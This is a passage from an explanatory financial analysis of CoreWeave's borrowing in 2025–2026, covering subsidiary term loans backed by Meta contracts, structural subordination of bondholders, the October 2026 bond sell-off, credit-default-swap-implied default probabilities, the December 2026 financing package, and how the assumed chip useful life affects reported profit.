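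Fitch rated CoreWeave itself BB− in 2025, according to *Fitch awards first-time ’BB-’ rating to CoreWeave, $1.5 billion senior notes included*. That is three steps below investment grade and six below the rating Fitch expects to give DDTL 4.5.

Most of the gap comes from Meta, whose contract backed DDTL 4.0. Friedman's *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* compares that loan with DDTL 5.0, which CoreWeave closed seven weeks later with the same lead banks and basic structure. The loans differed mainly in their customers, and DDTL 5.0 had an interest rate 2.25 percentage points higher and a much lower credit rating. CoreWeave, the parent company, guaranteed only DDTL 5.0, yet lenders accepted a lower rate on DDTL 4.0, so they evidently valued Meta's contract far more than CoreWeave's guarantee.

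The expected yield on CoreWeave's next loan was much closer to Meta's borrowing rate than to the yield on CoreWeave's own unsecured debt. In November 2026, Meta sold five-year notes paying 5.85%, and CoreWeave said its next loan would yield 7% to 7.5%. *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan, and Whose Risk Under It* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that an unsecured CoreWeave bond due in 2031 yielded 17.9%. Part of the loan's extra 1.15 to 1.65 percentage points over Meta's notes probably covers the risk that CoreWeave fails to deliver.

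It also helps that DDTL 4.0 is less than half the value of the contracts supporting it. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion supported the loan. However, revenue from those contracts also has to cover interest and running costs.

### How far non-recourse goes

A loan is non-recourse if the lenders can claim the pledged assets but not the parent's other property. CoreWeave told investors that DDTL 4.5 "demonstrates repeatability of non-recourse asset-backed financings" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave: Who Borrowed, and Who Pays*).

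CoreWeave reported $5.3 billion of non-recourse debt at the end of September 2026, equal to only about 30% of what it owed on DDTLs. Most of it was DDTL 4.0. The parent company had guaranteed all the other DDTLs, except for the borrowing by one of the two DDTL 3.0 subsidiaries. CoreWeave's balance sheet also includes the non-recourse loans, because CoreWeave owns the subsidiaries that owe them.

Even without a guarantee, the parent remains the sponsor, the company that sets up and supports the deal. It has to pay for the equipment the loan does not cover, a share that is less than 10%, or under $500 million, for DDTL 4.5. It also has to keep the machines running, and it has data-centre leases that typically last 12 to 15 years, far longer than the customer contracts.

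If the customer defaults, a non-recourse loan protects the parent from having to repay the subsidiary's debt. In the illustrative contract, the subsidiary still owes $30.7 million when the customer stops paying after two years. If the lenders recover $20 million from the chips, they lose the other $10.7 million on a non-recourse loan, while a guarantee would make the parent pay it. Even with a non-recourse loan, the parent loses the equipment and its own investment in the deal, and may have to keep paying rent on the building. It might also choose to help the subsidiary, because it needs the same lenders for its next loan.

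Lenders have less protection if CoreWeave fails to deliver. Meta pays only for service it receives, and is entitled to a refund of prepaid fees if events outside either company's control cause a long enough delay. OpenAI can cancel an order and reclaim unused prepayments after 30 days of such delay. CoreWeave owes both refunds regardless of the loan's recourse terms, and by then it may have spent much of the money on construction.

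Lenders to the Meta deals therefore take on some of the risk that CoreWeave fails to deliver, even though they charge an interest rate close to Meta's own. They could avoid this risk if the customer had to pay in all circumstances. SpaceX reportedly must pay even if the equipment fails under its lease of GPUs from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo. CoreWeave's published customer agreements don't include such terms.

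DDTL 4.0 instead protects its lenders with a cash trap. If CoreWeave breaches the customer contract badly enough to let the customer terminate it, the subsidiary keeps all the deal's cash for the lenders rather than passing any to the parent. In the illustrative contract, the parent would lose the $9.8 million a year it normally receives. This can leave it short of money for its bonds and rent even though the lenders have made no claim on the parent. DDTLs 3.0, 5.0 and 5.5 contain similar terms.

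By late November 2026 CoreWeave had disclosed no cash trap, refund or contract termination, and it said it was complying with its covenants. In the third quarter, however, it moved $1.9 billion of customers' prepayments out of deferred revenue in its accounts "as contracts became cancellable". The wording shows that some customers had gained a right to cancel, but not whether any intended to use it.

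Non-recourse terms protect CoreWeave best if Meta stops paying, which is unlikely. A construction delay is more likely, and CoreWeave, as the parent company, would bear much of the cost.

The separation also only partly protects the lenders if the parent fails. DDTL 4.0 has a second cash trap that takes effect if the parent goes bankrupt, so money from Meta's contract would stay with the lenders. But Meta would still pay only for working machines, so the lenders would need CoreWeave's staff to keep running them or another operator to take over before Meta gained the right to leave.

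## Borrowing by the parent company and the 2026 bond sell-off

Dina reported from CoreWeave's balance sheet that the company owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) put the total three months earlier at $35.6 billion. Delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs) made up nearly three-quarters of CoreWeave's debt at the end of 2024 but less than two-fifths at the end of September 2026. The parent company, CoreWeave, Inc., either owed nearly all the rest directly or would have to pay it if a subsidiary did not.

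### What the loans leave the parent to pay

Lenders to the subsidiaries rarely cover the whole cost of the equipment. Under DDTL 5.5, an August 2026 loan, they advance at most 70% of the capital spending on any funding date, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The parent buys the chips and sells them to the subsidiary, but it can't charge the subsidiary more than that 70%. For $100 million of equipment, the parent has to provide $30 million itself, unless the customer prepays enough to cover the gap.

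The parent also pays deposits on buildings and machines, head-office costs and the interest on its own debt. It receives no money from a new project until the project's machines are working, and the faster CoreWeave grows, the more projects it has at that stage.

Between January and September 2026, CoreWeave added a net $25.9 billion of debt, of which Cape Fear Advisors traced $8.0 billion to the DDTLs. The other $17.9 billion was parent-level debt or vendor financing (credit from equipment suppliers). CoreWeave raised $14.5 billion from bonds and convertible notes alone. Customer prepayments added $3.5 billion to operating cash and private share sales brought in $3.0 billion, together less than half of what the company raised from unsecured debt.

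### Bonds, convertible notes and the credit line

In May 2025, after its listing, CoreWeave sold its first unsecured bonds (bonds without collateral), raising $2 billion, $500 million more than planned (CoreWeave, 2025). Fitch rated both the company and the bonds BB− that year, which is below investment grade. In November 2026, Dina still described CoreWeave's bonds as junk, the informal name for that category.

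| Sold | Type | Amount | Interest rate | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | bonds | $2.0 billion | 9.25% | 2030 |
| July 2025 | bonds | $1.75 billion | 9% | 2031 |
| December 2025 | convertible notes | $2.6 billion | 1.75% | 2031 |
| April 2026 | bonds | $2.75 billion | 9.75% | October 2031 |
| April 2026 | convertible notes | $4.0 billion | 1.75% | 2032 |
| June 2026 | bonds | $1.25 billion | 9.625% | July 2032 |
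| June 2026 | bonds | €2.0 billion | 8.5% | July 2032 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | convertible notes | $4.2 billion | – | 2033 |

These total about $20.8 billion, using the dollar value for the June sale from Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on €2 Billion Euro Notes and $1.25 Billion Notes* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave also drew $1.2 billion on its bank credit line, on which it had owed nothing in June. Vendor financing for which the parent was liable rose from $4.2 billion to $6.9 billion in the same quarter.

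Convertible notes pay much less interest because the holder can exchange them for shares if the share price rises far enough. Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $4 billion convertible senior notes offering* explains that CoreWeave can settle conversions in cash, shares or both. If the share price stays low, holders have no reason to convert, and CoreWeave must repay the notes in cash.

At the time of the listing, Intrator expected a public company with a credit rating to borrow more cheaply. CoreWeave then repaid a parent-level loan that charged 9.65%, but its dollar bonds of April and June 2026 cost about the same. A general rise in interest rates may have hidden some improvement. The listing did help CoreWeave borrow far more at the parent level, where it had owed only about $1 billion, excluding vendor financing, at the end of 2024.

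### Why bondholders rank behind the subsidiaries' lenders

Most of the income from CoreWeave's large contracts goes first to subsidiaries with their own lenders. As the subsidiaries' shareholder, the parent receives only what is left after their creditors are paid, and the parent's bondholders depend on that remainder. Lawyers call this structural subordination because it results from which company in the group owes the debt. It applies even if the bonds are labelled "senior".

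Suppose a subsidiary's chips and contract are worth $60 million and it owes its lenders $50 million. The parent owes bondholders $40 million and has no other assets. The lenders recover everything, and the remaining $10 million gives bondholders 25 cents on the dollar. If the chips and contract lose one-sixth of their value, falling to $50 million, the lenders still recover everything and the bondholders get nothing.

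The parent's guarantees of most DDTLs can further reduce what the bondholders recover. If the subsidiary's assets in the example are worth only $40 million, its lenders are still owed $10 million and can claim it from a parent that has guaranteed the loan. If the parent has $20 million of other property and all these claims rank equally, the bondholders receive $16 million instead of $20 million.

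CoreWeave (2026) said that certain wholly owned subsidiaries guarantee the April bonds, which gives bondholders some protection. But these guarantees are also unsecured, so a lender with collateral in one of those subsidiaries still has first claim on it.

### The sell-off of October 2026

Investors were already selling AI-related shares in early October. In *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, Phillips and Peck (2026) report that a semiconductor share index fell for six straight days and that a series of share offerings were delayed, including one by Firmus, an Australian data-centre operator backed by Nvidia.

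CoreWeave's bonds began to fall on Tuesday 13 October. The next morning, US inflation for September came in higher than expected, and the yield on ten-year US government debt briefly passed 5.30%. CoreWeave's bonds fell again, and the yield on those due in July 2032 rose above 15%. Its shares lost about 15.5% that day, their biggest daily fall since February. Intrator wrote to staff that there would be times "when the market misunderstands and acts irrationally" and that he was confident in the business model.

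On Thursday, the yield on the bonds sold in April and due in 2031 passed 16%, and the shares fell another 6% before the market opened, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached about 1,000 basis points, or 10% of the insured amount each year. The shares kept falling after that week, and by 10 November they had lost more than 40% in about a month, according to Wheatley's *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (2026).

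A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and receives every promised payment, so the yield rises when the price falls. A yield of 16% on the 9.75% bonds due in October 2031 implies a price of about 79 cents per dollar of face value. CoreWeave had sold $1 billion of these bonds in April at 102 cents per dollar, so in six months the buyers had lost more than a fifth of what they paid.

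The fall in the bonds' price made new borrowing more expensive for CoreWeave. Another $1 billion of bonds at 16% would cost $160 million a year in interest, compared with $97.5 million at the April rate. Interest payments on the existing bonds did not change, because their rate is fixed.

### Three explanations for the fall

Phillips and Peck found the immediate cause of Wednesday's sell-off hard to identify but suggested that rising interest rates might have contributed. When government debt pays more, investors usually want higher yields from companies too. But CoreWeave's bonds had started falling the day before the inflation report, and the rise in long-term government yields reversed by Wednesday evening. According to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026), the average yield on bonds below investment grade was 8.41% that day, the highest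 in 18 months but more than six percentage points below the yield on CoreWeave's 2032 bonds. The general level of interest rates therefore explains little of the gap between CoreWeave's yields and those of other risky borrowers.

CoreWeave's own debt is a better explanation for that gap. It had reached almost $50 billion, and the company was still spending far more than it earned. In August, CoreWeave had raised the top of its capital-spending forecast for the year to $39 billion, about three times expected revenue. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that investors disliked speculative borrowing that companies would have to refinance at "punishingly high rates".

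Investors' fears can make this problem worse. Higher yields make it harder for CoreWeave to finish its projects, which increases the chance of default and gives investors a reason to demand still higher yields. However, none of the bonds or convertible notes in the table is due before 2030, so CoreWeave needed new money for construction more urgently than money to repay them.

Doubts about AI spending as a whole probably explain the timing better than CoreWeave's debt. Its borrowing had already been growing for months, and other AI shares fell in the same weeks as its own. BNN Bloomberg reported concern that large technology companies' spending, expected to exceed $700 billion in 2026, was straining their cash. CoreWeave would suffer early if that spending slowed, because it sells to those companies and borrows to serve them.

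### How default insurance implies a probability

Investors can insure a company's debt with a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and if the company defaults, the seller covers the part of the debt that creditors do not recover. At a premium of 1,000 basis points, or 10%, insurance on $10 million of CoreWeave's debt cost about $1 million a year.

A simple calculation turns this premium into a probability of default. Let *s* be the yearly premium as a share of the insured debt and *R* the share that creditors recover after a default. The seller then loses 1 − *R* per dollar. If the premium exactly covers the seller's expected losses, the yearly default rate is *s* ÷ (1 − *R*). With the same rate throughout, the probability of default (PD) within five years is:

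*PD = 1 − exp(−5s ÷ (1 − R))*

The exponential term is the chance that the company survives all five years. With *s* = 0.10, the answer depends heavily on the assumed recovery.

| Recovery after default | Implied yearly default rate | Implied chance of default in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 46% |
| 40% | 16.7% | 57% |
| 50% | 20% | 63% |

BNN Bloomberg reported an implied probability of default of nearly 63%, up from about 30% a year earlier. The 63% figure is consistent with assuming that bondholders would recover half of what they are owed. The more usual assumption of 40% gives a probability of 57% for the same premium, because sellers of default protection lose more on each default and need fewer defaults to justify the premium. Bondholders who rank behind the subsidiaries' lenders might recover even less, which would lower the implied probability further.

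These percentages are not forecasts, because the formula assumes that the premium covers only expected losses. Sellers also want to be paid for taking risk, especially when defaults would coincide with other losses. If half of CoreWeave's premium was payment for risk, the five-year probability of default at 40% recovery would be 34% instead of 57%. Demand can also push up the premium when the company's prospects haven't changed, for example when lenders rush to insure existing loans.

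The increase over the year is more informative than the level. Some of the increase may come from investors charging more to bear risk, but a doubling of the implied probability is still good evidence that they had become much more worried about CoreWeave.

### The November financing plan

On 10 November, CoreWeave announced that it did not intend to issue more unsecured parent-level debt through 2027 "at current yields". It could still sell bonds if yields fall, or raise other parent-level funding. Dina reported that Agrawal, the finance chief, projected less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt through 2027, although this limit may also include share sales.

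CoreWeave expected to meet most of its funding needs through 2027 from loans to subsidiaries, prepayments, vendor financing and its own cash flow. It told investors that the loans could cover 70% to 100% of the related capital spending. Customers had prepaid on 70% of its deals in 2026, and some had paid the full contract value in advance. The company expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months, more than two and a half times the cash that prepayments had added in the first nine months of the year.

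The plan moves much of the financing from bondholders to customers. Prepayments are harder to obtain from customers that are short of money. Vendor financing is still debt, because the parent owes the money to its suppliers.

### The $9.5 billion package of December

On 7 December, CoreWeave announced "more than $9.5 billion" of new capital for the parent and its subsidiaries. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) divided the total into four parts in *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays*.

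| Part | Amount | Who provides it | What CoreWeave gives in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 4.5 | up to $4.35 billion | lenders | a subsidiary repays it with interest, mainly from Meta's payments |
| Units of shares and warrants | $3.0 billion | Jane Street | part of the company, with no repayment |
| Shares sold on the market | about $0.65 billion | various investors | part of the company, with no repayment |
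| Prepayment | more than $1.5 billion | a new customer | computing service, or possibly a refund |

Nearly half of the total is therefore a loan to a subsidiary. The loan pays for equipment to serve Meta, but it adds to the debt that ranks ahead of the parent's bondholders. The $3.65 billion of equity helps those bondholders because CoreWeave does not have to repay it.

Jane Street, also a CoreWeave customer, agreed to buy 50 million units at $60 each. It took 7 million as shares and 43 million as pre-funded warrants, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027*. Each warrant gives the holder a share later for a nominal further payment. The warrants let Jane Street pay now without immediately becoming a much larger shareholder, and their terms stop a holder from exercising them if doing so would raise its ownership above 9.9%.

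Each unit also includes an ordinary warrant, the right to buy another share for $95 until December 2031. CoreWeave described the $60 as a 25% premium to the last closing price of $47.94. The premium is that large only if the warrant is worth almost nothing, but the buyer gains from any rise above $95 over five years and can let the warrant lapse if the price stays lower.

Cape Fear Advisors valued the warrant with a standard option model, in which options on more volatile shares are worth more. At an assumed volatility of 60% to 100% a year, the warrant was worth about $18 to $32, so Jane Street was in effect paying $28 to $42 for the share itself. The premium becomes a discount at any volatility above about 46%. A volatility well above that seems reasonable, because CoreWeave's shares had fallen 15.5% in one day in October and about 12% on the last trading day before the announcement. The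 model value is still an estimate, since Jane Street might not be able to sell 50 million warrants at that price.

Existing shareholders bear this cost through dilution, as each existing share represents a smaller part of the company. CoreWeave lost $709 million in the third quarter, or $1.27 a share, which implies about 558 million shares. The 50 million new shares equal 9% of that number, and CoreWeave would issue another 50 million if Jane Street exercised every $95 warrant. CoreWeave would then receive another $4.75 billion, but would be selling the shares below their market price.

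As recently as September, CoreWeave had paid $566 million for capped calls, contracts that offset dilution when its share price is between $97.85 and $199.70. The December warrants expose shareholders to new dilution at share prices from $95 upwards, with no upper limit. CoreWeave may have accepted these terms because borrowing the same $3 billion at 16% would have cost about $480 million a year in interest.

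### The claim that contracts are funded through 2027

CoreWeave said the December transactions met its funding needs for existing contracts through 2027. According to 钛媒体's *CoreWeave称已落实2027年底前积压订单所需融资* (2026), this covers only the parent company's share of the cost of delivering the current backlog. Subsidiaries may still need new loans for their share, and the claim does not cover contracts CoreWeave has yet to sign or construction after 2027.

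Some of the money had not arrived when CoreWeave made the claim. The company still expected more than $10.5 billion in prepayments and deposits, made up of the $9 billion announced in November and the new customer's payment. It was also still completing the DDTL 4.5 agreement.

The rough calculation below estimates how much the new money could cover. Cape Fear Advisors found that $11.0 billion of CoreWeave's debt principal was due in 2027, up from $6.2 billion three months earlier. It calculated that 43% to 62% of the $11.0 billion was outside the DDTLs, assuming CoreWeave kept repaying those loans at the third-quarter pace. No bonds or convertible notes are due that year, so most of the debt outside the DDTLs is probably vendor financing. The interest line below covers the bonds and convertible notes, except those due in 2033.

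| October 2026 to December 2027 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Prepayments and deposits announced in November | 9.0 |
| Prepayment from the new customer | 1.5 |
| Units and market share sales, after fees | 3.6 |
| Debt due in 2027 outside the DDTLs | −4.7 to −6.8 |
| Interest on bonds and convertible notes | −1.3 |
| Left for equipment and other costs | 6.0 to 8.1 |

If CoreWeave's capital expenditure stayed at its 2026 rate of about $38 billion a year, it would total about $47.5 billion over these 15 months. The $6.0–8.1 billion left over would cover 13% to 17% of that, and loans and other sources would have to cover the rest. DDTL 4.5, with Meta as the customer, finances more than 90% of its equipment, but DDTL 5.5 finances at most 70%.

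The calculation leaves out CoreWeave's existing cash, further cash from operations and new vendor financing, all of which would help. It also leaves out overheads and rent on unfinished sites, and some of the prepayments may have to stay in subsidiaries. Not all of the $47.5 billion would be for existing contracts. On these figures, CoreWeave's claim is plausible if customers prepay on time and lenders continue to finance most of the equipment. A long construction delay could disrupt both the prepayments and the lending.

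CoreWeave also said that any further money the parent company raised in 2027 would mainly support growth, so it may well ask investors for more before the period ends. It added about $32 billion of contracts in the third quarter of 2026, and another quarter like that would bring equipment costs that the December claim does not cover.

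## Capital spending, chip depreciation and reported profit

In 2026 CoreWeave expected to spend nearly three dollars on equipment and buildings for every dollar of revenue. Most of that money does not count as a cost in the year CoreWeave spends it, because accountants spread the price of a machine over the years the company expects to use it. CoreWeave's reported profit therefore depends heavily on how many years of use it assumes.

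### Capital expenditure and revenue

The 2024 and 2025 figures are the cash CoreWeave (2026) reported paying for property and equipment. The 2026 figures are the company's November forecasts.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $8.7 billion | $10.3 billion | $37–39 billion |
| Revenue | $1.9 billion | $5.13 billion | $13.0–13.3 billion |
| Capital expenditure per dollar of revenue | $4.54 | $2.01 | about $2.90 |

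The table overstates both the improvement in 2025 and the reversal in 2026, because CoreWeave often receives equipment long before it pays for it. Its property and equipment rose from $11.9 billion to $30.6 billion during 2025, after $2.5 billion of depreciation, so it must have added about $21 billion of new assets. That is twice the cash it paid, and about $4.10 per dollar of revenue. CoreWeave still owed part of the difference at the end of the year, when its unpaid bills and accrued liabilities were $7.4 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier.

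CoreWeave's forecasts use its own measure of capital expenditure, which can differ widely from the cash it pays out. In the third quarter of 2026 it reported $14.5 billion of capital expenditure but paid $9.4 billion in cash, according to Global Data Center Hub.

Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus cash spent on equipment, avoids this problem. CoreWeave's was −$6.0 billion in 2024 and −$7.3 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it was −$17.9 billion, and the shortfall grew every quarter. CoreWeave covered the shortfall with money from lenders and shareholders and with its own cash reserves. Customers' prepayments already count as cash from operations, so they don't reduce the shortfall further.

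In November CoreWeave raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast from $35 billion to $37 billion because it planned to install equipment sooner, EconoTimes reported. It kept its forecast for active power at just over 1.85 gigawatts by the end of the year, and it already had more than 1.7 gigawatts in September. Much of the equipment that arrived in late 2026 will therefore probably not start earning money until 2027.

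### Machines waiting for buildings

CoreWeave cut its 2025 spending forecast from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, a reduction of $8.5 billion, or about 40%, at the midpoints. The main cause was the developer's delay rather than weaker customer demand. CoreWeave can't install servers in a building until it has power and cooling.

An asset's cost stays in an account called construction in progress until the asset is ready for use. The account can include servers in crates, partly wired clusters and unfinished electrical work. Depreciation starts only when the asset enters service. If servers arrive in November and the building opens in March, their cost does not reduce profit for those four months, although CoreWeave may already be paying interest on the debt that paid for them.

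CoreWeave's measure of capital expenditure seems to leave out much of this unfinished work, which would explain how the company could add about $21 billion of assets in a year for which it forecast capital expenditure of $12–14 billion. If so, the cut in the forecast mainly reflected a change in when equipment would enter service, and CoreWeave still had to pay for much of that equipment.

CoreWeave's other figures from the period also point to late construction. It spent $4.1 billion in cash on equipment in the fourth quarter, up from $3.3 billion in the third, and its backlog had nearly doubled in the third quarter, shortly before it cut the forecast. Finviz's *Can CoreWeave Maintain More Than 60% EBITDA Margins Amid Rising CapEx?* reports that CoreWeave expected its capital expenditure in 2026 to be more than double that of 2025. It would have had little reason to plan such an increase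 if it had too few customers.

The accounts don't show the cost of a GPU becoming outdated during a delay. A GPU that spends six months in construction in progress isn't depreciated during that time, but it is six months closer to competing with Nvidia's next generation. Its six years of depreciation will also end six months later than they would have without the delay.

### Data-centre leases and Core Scientific

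CoreWeave rents most of its buildings, so its largest property commitments appear as leases rather than capital expenditure. Its operating lease liabilities, which are separate from its debt, are the present value of the rent it owes on leases that have begun. They rose from $2.6 billion at the end of 2024 to $8.2 billion at the end of 2025, with $3.5 billion of the increase in the last quarter.

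A company's balance sheet does not include leases that it has signed but that have not yet begun. In late 2025 CoreWeave disclosed about $34 billion of payments on such leases, more than twice its debt at the time. The leases were due to begin between then and 2028.

The leases typically last 12 to 15 years, so each building has to house two or three generations of chips to pay for itself. If CoreWeave can't find customers for the second generation, it still owes the rent. Rent can also begin before the machines in the building are running, which reduces profit during periods of fast growth.

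In July 2025 CoreWeave tried to avoid some of this rent by agreeing to buy Core Scientific, one of its largest landlords. Core Scientific had rejected CoreWeave's offer of about $1 billion in cash a year earlier. The new offer was worth about $9 billion in CoreWeave shares. CoreWeave said the purchase would eliminate more than $10 billion of future lease payments and give it control of about 1.3 gigawatts of power.

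Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down on 30 October 2025. They would have received a fixed 0.1235 of a CoreWeave share for each of their own, so the offer's value moved with CoreWeave's share price. It was worth $20.40 a share when the companies announced it, but only about $17.30 when CoreWeave traded at $140. Two Seas Capital, a large shareholder in Core Scientific, had campaigned against the deal, arguing that it undervalued the company.

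Owning the buildings would also have raised CoreWeave's adjusted EBITDA, a profit measure calculated after rent but before depreciation and interest. If CoreWeave bought a building it had been renting, depreciation and perhaps interest would replace the rent. Adjusted EBITDA would rise by the full amount of the rent, even if the building cost CoreWeave just as much as before.

### The six-year useful life

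A company that buys a machine for $6 million and expects to use it for six years normally records $1 million of depreciation a year. The six years are the machine's useful life, which management estimates and auditors review. CoreWeave has used a six-year useful life for its servers since 2023.

Suppose a company owns $30 billion of equipment with no resale value. The table shows how the equipment's assumed life changes yearly depreciation. The last row subtracts the extra depreciation from CoreWeave's forecast of its 2026 adjusted operating income, which is operating profit before share-based pay and some acquisition costs. Wheatley put that forecast at $1.275–1.375 billion.

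| | Six years | Five years | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | $5.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Cost not yet depreciated after four years | $10.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $0 |
| 2026 adjusted operating income (midpoint) | $1.3 billion | $0.3 billion | −$1.2 billion |

Depreciating the chips over four years instead of six adds $2.5 billion a year in expense, nearly twice the forecast profit. A period of about 4.7 years would be enough to eliminate the profit.

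The example is close to CoreWeave's real size. In the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave reported adjusted EBITDA of $1.51 billion and adjusted operating income of $128 million. The $1.38 billion difference is almost entirely depreciation, which implies about $33 billion of equipment in use if all of it has a six-year life. This estimate is rough because some of CoreWeave's assets, such as building improvements, probably have longer lives.

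With a four-year useful life for its chips, CoreWeave reports lower profit in the first four years and higher profit in the next two than it would with a six-year life. Total depreciation over the six years is $30 billion either way, and the choice doesn't change how much cash the company paid for the chips or how much its customers owe. The longer life could lead investors to value the company on early profits that later costs will offset.

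Correcting an estimate of equipment life late can reduce annual profit more than starting with a cautious estimate. If the company records $5 billion of depreciation in each of the first two years and then decides that the equipment will last only four, it has to spread the remaining $20 billion over two years, which doubles depreciation to $10 billion a year. A fast-growing company can also look profitable for a long time with an estimate that is too generous, because the older equipment that might not last as long as assumed is a small part of the total.

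A five-year contract covers most of the equipment's assumed six-year life, and revenue in the sixth year depends on a renewal or a new customer. Under CoreWeave's older four-year contracts, a third of the equipment's original cost is still undepreciated when the contract ends.

### How long chips keep earning

Critics of long useful lives argue that chips become obsolete well before they stop working. Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every one or two years, and each does more calculations with the same electricity. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused large cloud companies of inflating their profits by extending useful lives while buying chips with a product cycle of two to three years. Amazon had already shortened the useful life of some of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025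 because of the pace of AI development.

Scarce electricity strengthens this argument. In a hypothetical example, one megawatt of old chips earns $10 million a year after running costs. New chips using the same megawatt would earn $22 million but cost $8 million a year in depreciation and interest, leaving $14 million. The owner therefore gains $4 million a year by replacing the old chips, even though they still make money. With spare power, the owner would run both sets of chips.

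The usual reply is that developers don't need the newest chips for every task. They can train large models on the latest generation and use older chips for smaller models or inference. Older chips also don't need to earn as much if their owner has repaid the loan that financed them.

Older chips still have to earn enough to cover their remaining depreciation. CoreWeave's claimed payback of 2.5 years implied that $100 million of equipment brought in about $39 million a year and cost about $12 million a year to run. Over a six-year life, depreciation is $16.7 million a year. To avoid an operating loss in the fifth and sixth years, the equipment has to bring in about $28 million a year, or 73% of the original rental price. In the more profitable illustrative contract, which brought in $55 million a year, the equivalent figure was about 60%.

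Rental prices in 2025 gave mixed results on these tests. In June, Amazon cut its on-demand price for servers with Nvidia's H100 chips to 56% of the earlier price. That drop would fail both tests, though Amazon's previous price was well above those of many smaller competitors. In November, Intrator said that CoreWeave had rented out H100s from an expiring contract at about 95% of the original price, which would pass easily. The H100 had been on the market for only about three years, so neither figure shows what a chip earns in its sixth year.

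Prices then rose sharply. According to Fortune (2026), Intrator said in August 2026 that older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier. CoreWeave raised prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, a total of nearly 38% if both increases applied to the same products. The 30% to 50% increase for older chips in the third quarter covered Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper generations, which include the A100 and H100 respectively. As Global Data Center Hub points out, these figures come from management's comments, not a published price index.

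So far, the evidence fits a six-year chip life better than a two- or three-year one. When CoreWeave's A100 contract ends in 2029, any A100s under it that the company bought in 2022 will be about seven years old. But CoreWeave signed that contract during a shortage, and it has spent far more on the chips it installed in 2025 and 2026. Those chips will reach their fifth year in about 2030. By then Nvidia will have released several more generations, and the shortage may have ended.

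Resale offers little protection if rental prices fall, because the price of a used chip depends on the rent it can still earn after running costs. Suppose an old GPU rents for $6,000 a year, costs $2,000 a year to run and has two years left. A buyer who wants a 15% return would pay about $6,500 for it. If the rent halves to $3,000 and the running cost stays the same, the yearly profit drops from $4,000 to $1,000 and the chip is worth only about $1,600, or 75% less. An owner selling tens of thousands of GPUs at once might get even less.

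### From adjusted EBITDA to net loss

CoreWeave publishes several measures of profit, each leaving out different costs. The table starts with the most favourable measure and subtracts those costs one at a time. The 2025 column comes from CoreWeave's results for that quarter. The 2026 figures for adjusted EBITDA and depreciation are minimum estimates. They assume that depreciation was no lower than in the previous quarter, when CoreWeave had less equipment in use.

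| $ million | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,365 | 3,661 |
| **Adjusted EBITDA** | 838 | at least 1,760 |
| Depreciation and related items | −621 | at least −1,380 |
| **Adjusted operating income** | 217 | 379 |
| Share-based pay and acquisition costs | −165 | −172 |
| **Operating income** | 52 | 207 |
| Net interest | −311 | −846 |
| Tax and other items | +149 | −70 |
| **Net loss** | −110 | −709 |

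Depreciation is by far the largest deduction, rising from 45% of revenue in 2024 to 48% in 2025 and about 54% in the second quarter of 2026. Adjusted EBITDA excludes depreciation, so it fell only from 64% of revenue to 59% over the same period, while adjusted operating income fell from 19% to 5%.

CoreWeave made an operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 after three quarterly losses. Adjusted operating income was well above management's forecast of $200–260 million. It was 10.4% of revenue, double the previous quarter's share but below the 15.9% of a year earlier. The improvement came partly from high prices on short contracts, and those prices could fall when more chips become available.

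The net loss grew more than sixfold between the two quarters, but this overstates how much the business deteriorated. A $127 million tax benefit more than halved the loss in the 2025 quarter, while tax and other items increased the loss in the 2026 quarter. Before those items, interest exceeded operating income by $259 million (19% of revenue) in the 2025 quarter and $639 million (17%) in the 2026 quarter, so the underlying loss grew slightly more slowly than revenue.

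CoreWeave's annual net loss rose by only about a third in 2025, which understates how much its results worsened. Most of the 2024 loss came from accounting adjustments for warrants and similar instruments. Without such adjustments, the loss would have risen from about $0.1 billion to $1.2 billion, mainly because net interest expense more than tripled.

The right measure depends on what a reader wants to know.

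| Measure | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|
| Adjusted EBITDA | whether customers pay more than it costs to run the machines |
| Adjusted operating income | whether they also cover the declining value of the machines |
| Operating income | whether they also cover staff pay in shares and the costs of acquisitions |
| Net profit or loss | what remains for shareholders after interest and tax |
| Free cash flow | how much money the company needs from outside |

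Adjusted EBITDA is useful to a lender with a five-year loan, who wants to know how much money is available for interest and repayments before the chips wear out. It is much less useful to a shareholder, because it leaves out the cost of the chips, which is CoreWeave's main cost. It also leaves out share-based pay, which uses no cash but dilutes shareholders. CoreWeave recorded $630 million of share-based pay in 2025, about 12% of revenue.

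None of these totals separates finished projects from unfinished ones. A fast-growing company pays for rent, staff and interest on capacity that is not yet earning revenue, so its losses can rise even if every completed contract is profitable. Unprofitable contracts would also not show up in the totals if high short-term prices elsewhere made up for their losses.

### Interest coverage

Interest coverage is a company's profit divided by its interest expense. At a ratio of 1, profit just covers the interest, and lenders generally want a much higher ratio. The ratio varies greatly with the measure of profit used.

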